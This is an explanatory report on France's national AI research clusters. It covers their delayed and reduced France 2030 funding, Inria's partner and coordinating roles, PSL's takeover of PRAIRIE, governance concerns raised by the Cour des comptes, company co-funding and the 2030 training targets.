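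### Three years from announcement to funding

The government announced the clusters in November 2021, just over a year after the 3IA institutes signed their funding agreements. It planned to spend €450 million on them over seven years. But France 2030 came under budget pressure, and in 2023 the government also had to fund generative AI, which it had not planned for. It cut the clusters' budget to €360 million over five years, according to the Cour des comptes.

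The total budget fell by a fifth, but the funding period was cut by a larger proportion, so the average annual budget rose from about €64 million to €72 million. The Court thought the renegotiation had disrupted the selection and made the projects less ambitious. It had already criticised the 3IA institutes' four-year grants as too short compared with those of their German equivalents, and the clusters' five years is only a small improvement.

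Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024, to coincide with the VivaTech trade fair. ANR committed the first money that November, about two years after the candidates submitted their bids. The Court blamed the delay on France 2030's complicated governance and the habit of waiting for political announcements at yearly events such as VivaTech. Any decision above €15 million needs the approval of a committee of senior officials and then of the Prime Minister, which takes several months. Every cluster grant needed this approval, since the smallest was €20 million. Part of the delay was more justified, because officials and candidates held several rounds of discussions to improve the projects.

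Meanwhile, the State provided bridging money so that the 3IA institutes could keep working. By 30 June 2025, ANR had paid the clusters €61.2 million, or 17% of the total.

### Where is Inria a partner?

Four of the nine clusters are the former 3IA institutes. Hi! PARIS, PostGenAI@Paris and DATAIA grew out of centres that had developed without the 3IA label, while ENACT and SequoIA had no comparable predecessor. The grant figures below come from the Gouvernement's *France 2030* (2024), a press release on the winners, and the figures for company contributions come from the Court. The information on Inria's status comes mostly from AEF info's *Clusters IA*, a survey of the nine projects from the same week as the press release.

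| Cluster | Host institution | State grant | Company co-funding | Inria's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI (Paris) | Université PSL | €75 million | 33% | Partner, formerly host |
| MIAI Cluster (Grenoble) | Université Grenoble Alpes | €70 million | 36% | Partner in the 3IA institute, probably still one |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, with HEC Paris | €70 million | 43% | Partner |
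| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | €35 million | 42% | Partner |
| ENACT (Lorraine and Strasbourg) | Université de Lorraine | €30 million | 48% | Partner |
| DATAIA-Cluster (Saclay) | Université Paris-Saclay | €20 million | 220% | Inria researcher as deputy director |
| ANITI IA Cluster (Toulouse) | Université de Toulouse | €20 million | 20% | No known membership |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 (Nice) | Université Côte d'Azur | €20 million | 222% | Partner |
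| SequoIA (Rennes) | Université de Rennes | €20 million | 45% | Unclear |

Inria is thus a named partner in at least five clusters, which together receive €230 million, nearly two-thirds of the money. It probably belongs to others too. Éric Gaussier, MIAI's director, told AEF info that the Grenoble consortium had kept its governance and added the universities of Clermont Auvergne and Savoie Mont Blanc, so there is little reason to think Inria left. At Saclay, Frédéric Chazal, a research director at Inria, is one of DATAIA's two deputy directors.

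It is harder to tell whether Inria belongs to SequoIA, the Rennes cluster. AEF info's list of members includes four universities, seven engineering and other specialist schools, and a military academy, but no national research bodies, not even CNRS. Inria's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it isn't a member, especially as it has a centre in the city. Its absence in Toulouse is stronger evidence, because it wasn't a member of the earlier institute there either.

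The clusters also cover more of the places where Inria has centres. The 3IA programme had left out Saclay, Nancy and Rennes, but each now has a cluster in its city or region. Lyon submitted its own bid but was not selected.

The combined funding of the former 3IA institutes rose from €74.5 million in their first term to €185 million, but most of the increase went to Paris and Grenoble. Even Grenoble received less than it had requested, which was nearly €100 million. Nice, where Inria's scientific share is best documented, received €20 million for five years, barely more than the €19 million it had received for the previous period. Its executive director, Diana Sebbar, said that the partners would have to rework their economic model.

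### Why did PSL take over PRAIRIE?

AEF info and the Court both mention PRAIRIE's new host without explaining the change. The most likely reason is that the State wanted the clusters to train far more students. Higher education had been a minor part of the strategy's first phase, and the Court found that the State never carried out the separate training programme it had planned. In the second phase, training became a main aim of the sites. This favoured universities as hosts because they award the degrees.

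The Court argued that only a university could bring together research, higher education and innovation at a site. A university or a group of higher education institutions hosts each of the nine clusters, so Inria would have been the exception if it had stayed in charge in Paris.

The change also fits a wider plan for French research. In a June 2023 report to the government, Philippe Gillet, a university professor, proposed that national research bodies should coordinate subjects across the country while universities organised research locally. The Cour des comptes' audit of the resulting agencies, *Les agences de programmes* (2025), traces Inria's own move in this direction to 2021, when Inria and the State agreed on a strategic plan for it to become a "programme agency". The clusters' candidates had probably submitted their bids before Gillet reported, so his proposal is unlikely to have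 decided who would host PRAIRIE, but the 2021 plan had already given Inria a reason to give up running a single site.

Inria remains a partner in PRAIRIE-PSAI, along with the other founding institutions. Its researchers can still take part, and Isabelle Ryl still directs the institute. However, Inria and PSL have swapped administrative roles. PSL now manages the grant, and Inria has to account to PSL for its part.

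PRAIRIE-PSAI also has broader aims than the institute Inria hosted. PSL plans to offer a full AI curriculum from bachelor's to doctoral level, extend research to the humanities and arts, and help create 50 deep-tech companies by 2030. Much of this is outside Inria's usual work in computer science and mathematics.

### Inria as national coordinator

Inria has coordinated the research part of the national AI strategy since June 2019. In April 2024, a new mission letter renewed this role, added higher education, and called for Inria to set up a monthly committee on both subjects. The committee began work that autumn. The Court had recommended such a committee in 2023, with France Universités, the association of university heads, as co-chair. It now considers the recommendation implemented, but does not say whether France Universités became co-chair.

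In the strategy's second phase, Inria steers programmes worth €481 million, alone or with others, which is 70% of the phase's budget for research and higher education. Most of the €481 million goes to the clusters. The rest is made up of €73 million for a research programme that Inria runs with CNRS and CEA, €40 million for a scheme for chairs, and €8 million for open-source software such as scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

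Steering a programme does not mean controlling its money. Several bodies share the work on the clusters:

| Task | Responsible body |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the whole AI strategy | National AI coordinator, based in the economy ministry |
| Approving the spending | The government's investment secretariat and, for large sums, the Prime Minister |
| Organising the call and jury, signing contracts, paying grants | ANR |
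| Steering the cluster programme | Inria |
| Following its progress for the State | Two directorates of the research ministry |
| Reviewing results during the programme | Independent experts appointed by ANR |

Since January 2024, Inria has also housed a programme agency for digital research, which covers software and algorithms. The government created seven such agencies within six national research bodies to propose research priorities and coordinate national programmes. They are not separate legal entities, and the head of each research body chairs its agency. The government gave most of them, including Inria's, a little under €1 million a year for running costs.

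Inria's agency is by far the largest. It expected to have the equivalent of 56 full-time staff in 2025, out of 75 across the six agencies whose staff the Court could count. But only about three worked on the agency itself. The others steered research programmes, including the AI programme, and carried out parts of them. Most of the agency's €47 million budget for 2025 was also for research programmes. The cluster grants are separate from this budget because ANR pays them to the hosts.

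### Can Inria oversee a programme in which it takes part?

The Court found that the bodies involved in AI research still had trouble dividing the work and sharing information. ANR manages the contracts, but it was less clear how far it should also follow the projects' performance, and how it should work with Inria and the national coordinator. As an example, the Court cited Inria's eventual role in monitoring and evaluating the clusters, which was still unsettled in November 2025, a year after ANR had committed the money.

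That criticism concerns unclear roles and does not allege bias. The Court discusses impartiality in its other report, on the programme agencies. During the budget debates for 2024 and 2025, members of parliament worried that a research body with an agency might not act impartially on behalf of the whole field. The Court answered that the agencies must both be and appear impartial for other institutions to trust them.

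The government did not require research bodies to separate their agencies from their other work, and their arrangements differ. CEA tries to keep its agencies' decisions independent of its own research interests. At CNRS, the agency's executive director does not sit on any of the organisation's decision-making bodies. Inria integrated its agency much more closely, which has practical advantages because the agency can use Inria's staff and knowledge of the field. Inria was also more open than the others in one respect. It was the only one to publish a job description for the executive director, and it hired someone from industry.

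If some of the clusters perform poorly and the State has to decide which to keep funding, Inria could be advising on a choice between PRAIRIE-PSAI, where it is a partner, and ANITI, where it apparently isn't. It might also favour indicators that suit its own teams' research. A university outside Inria's network could reasonably doubt the result even if Inria had acted fairly.

Still, neither report cites a case in which Inria favoured its own sites. An international jury assessed the projects, and ANR rather than Inria ran the competition. Grant sizes are weak evidence of favouritism either way. Clusters with Inria as a named partner received more on average, but Inria tends to have researchers where AI research is already strong, and Nice received one of the four smallest grants despite Inria's large role there.

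The Court's recommendations would increase Inria's influence. It wants ANR to shift gradually from programmes that follow national priorities towards open calls, where researchers propose their own subjects. It also wants Inria's agency to help universities plan how many permanent AI staff they need. The clusters would lose the main outside check on Inria's steering if ANR withdrew from them.

In its report on the agencies, the Cour des comptes proposed that each agency have written internal rules and tell its partners' committee, which acts as a board, about certain staffing and budget decisions. It also proposed that the research ministry and Hcéres develop a common method for evaluating the agencies. These safeguards would help, but they don't directly address Inria's double role in the clusters. It would be simpler to leave judgments on individual clusters to ANR's independent experts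 and let Inria coordinate the network.

When the Court presented its findings to the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, it also explained that it could draw only initial conclusions about the agencies, as its inquiry had taken place before their trial phase ended.

### More company money, but few permanent posts

The Court judged the clusters a better long-term structure than the 3IA institutes. They ended the distinction between centres with and without the 3IA label, which the Court had asked the State to clarify in 2023. They also have more clearly defined specialities, such as aeronautics in Toulouse and cybersecurity in Rennes, which makes them more likely to complement one another.

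Companies promised more than the Court had expected. The call set a minimum contribution of 20%, which Toulouse only just met, while most clusters reached between 33% and 48%. The figures for Saclay and Nice exceed 200%, so they can only be percentages of the state grant. If the other figures use the same base, companies pledged about €210 million in total, 42% of it to Saclay and Nice, which receive only 11% of the state money.

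These amounts come from the clusters' financing plans, and companies may not pay all of them. In Nice, the pledge comes to about €44 million. That is an ambitious target, since the earlier institute counted nearly €16 million in investment from its work with industry between 2019 and 2023.

The Court's main criticism was that the state grants pay mostly for temporary contracts and hourly-paid teaching. A university can use such money to start a degree course, but it needs permanent lecturers to keep the course going. It usually has to take those posts from other subjects, then compete with the salaries companies offer AI specialists. The Court doubted that competitive calls could solve this. It wanted the State to include AI research and teaching in its regular multi-year contracts with universities and research bodies.

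The €40 million chairs scheme, AI Faculty France, would have dealt with part of the problem. The State would have paid for a research chair if the institution created a permanent post. It announced the scheme in May 2024, with Inria steering it, but by mid-2025 it had not chosen an organisation to run it or committed any money. It then moved the scheme to the strategy's third phase, as part of the Choose France for Science plan. The chairs that ANITI has advertised under an Inria initiative of the same name may be a first result.

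### How will the State judge the clusters?

ANR planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026. The targets concern the number of people who complete AI training each year:

| Level | 2023 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 9,000 | 34,000 |
| Master's | 21,000 | 45,000 |
| Doctorate | 2,200 | 3,600 |
| Continuing education | 7,000 | 19,000 |
| Total | 39,200 | 101,600 |

These numbers will reflect the universities' work far more than Inria's. Inria's researchers contribute most directly to doctoral training, which accounts for only about 2% of the planned increase. A cluster could meet its target by expanding bachelor's courses in which Inria plays almost no part, or miss it even if its Inria teams produced excellent research.

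The targets also depend on what counts as AI training. In a related €200 million skills programme, under which the 3IA institutes run four projects, the Court could not separate courses for AI specialists from courses in other subjects that include some AI. If the clusters count both together, universities could report rapid growth by adding AI modules to existing degrees.

The State launched the third phase of its strategy in February 2025 without a thorough evaluation of the first two. The Court's findings on the clusters predate ANR's first measurement, so they cover selection, funding and governance, but not performance.
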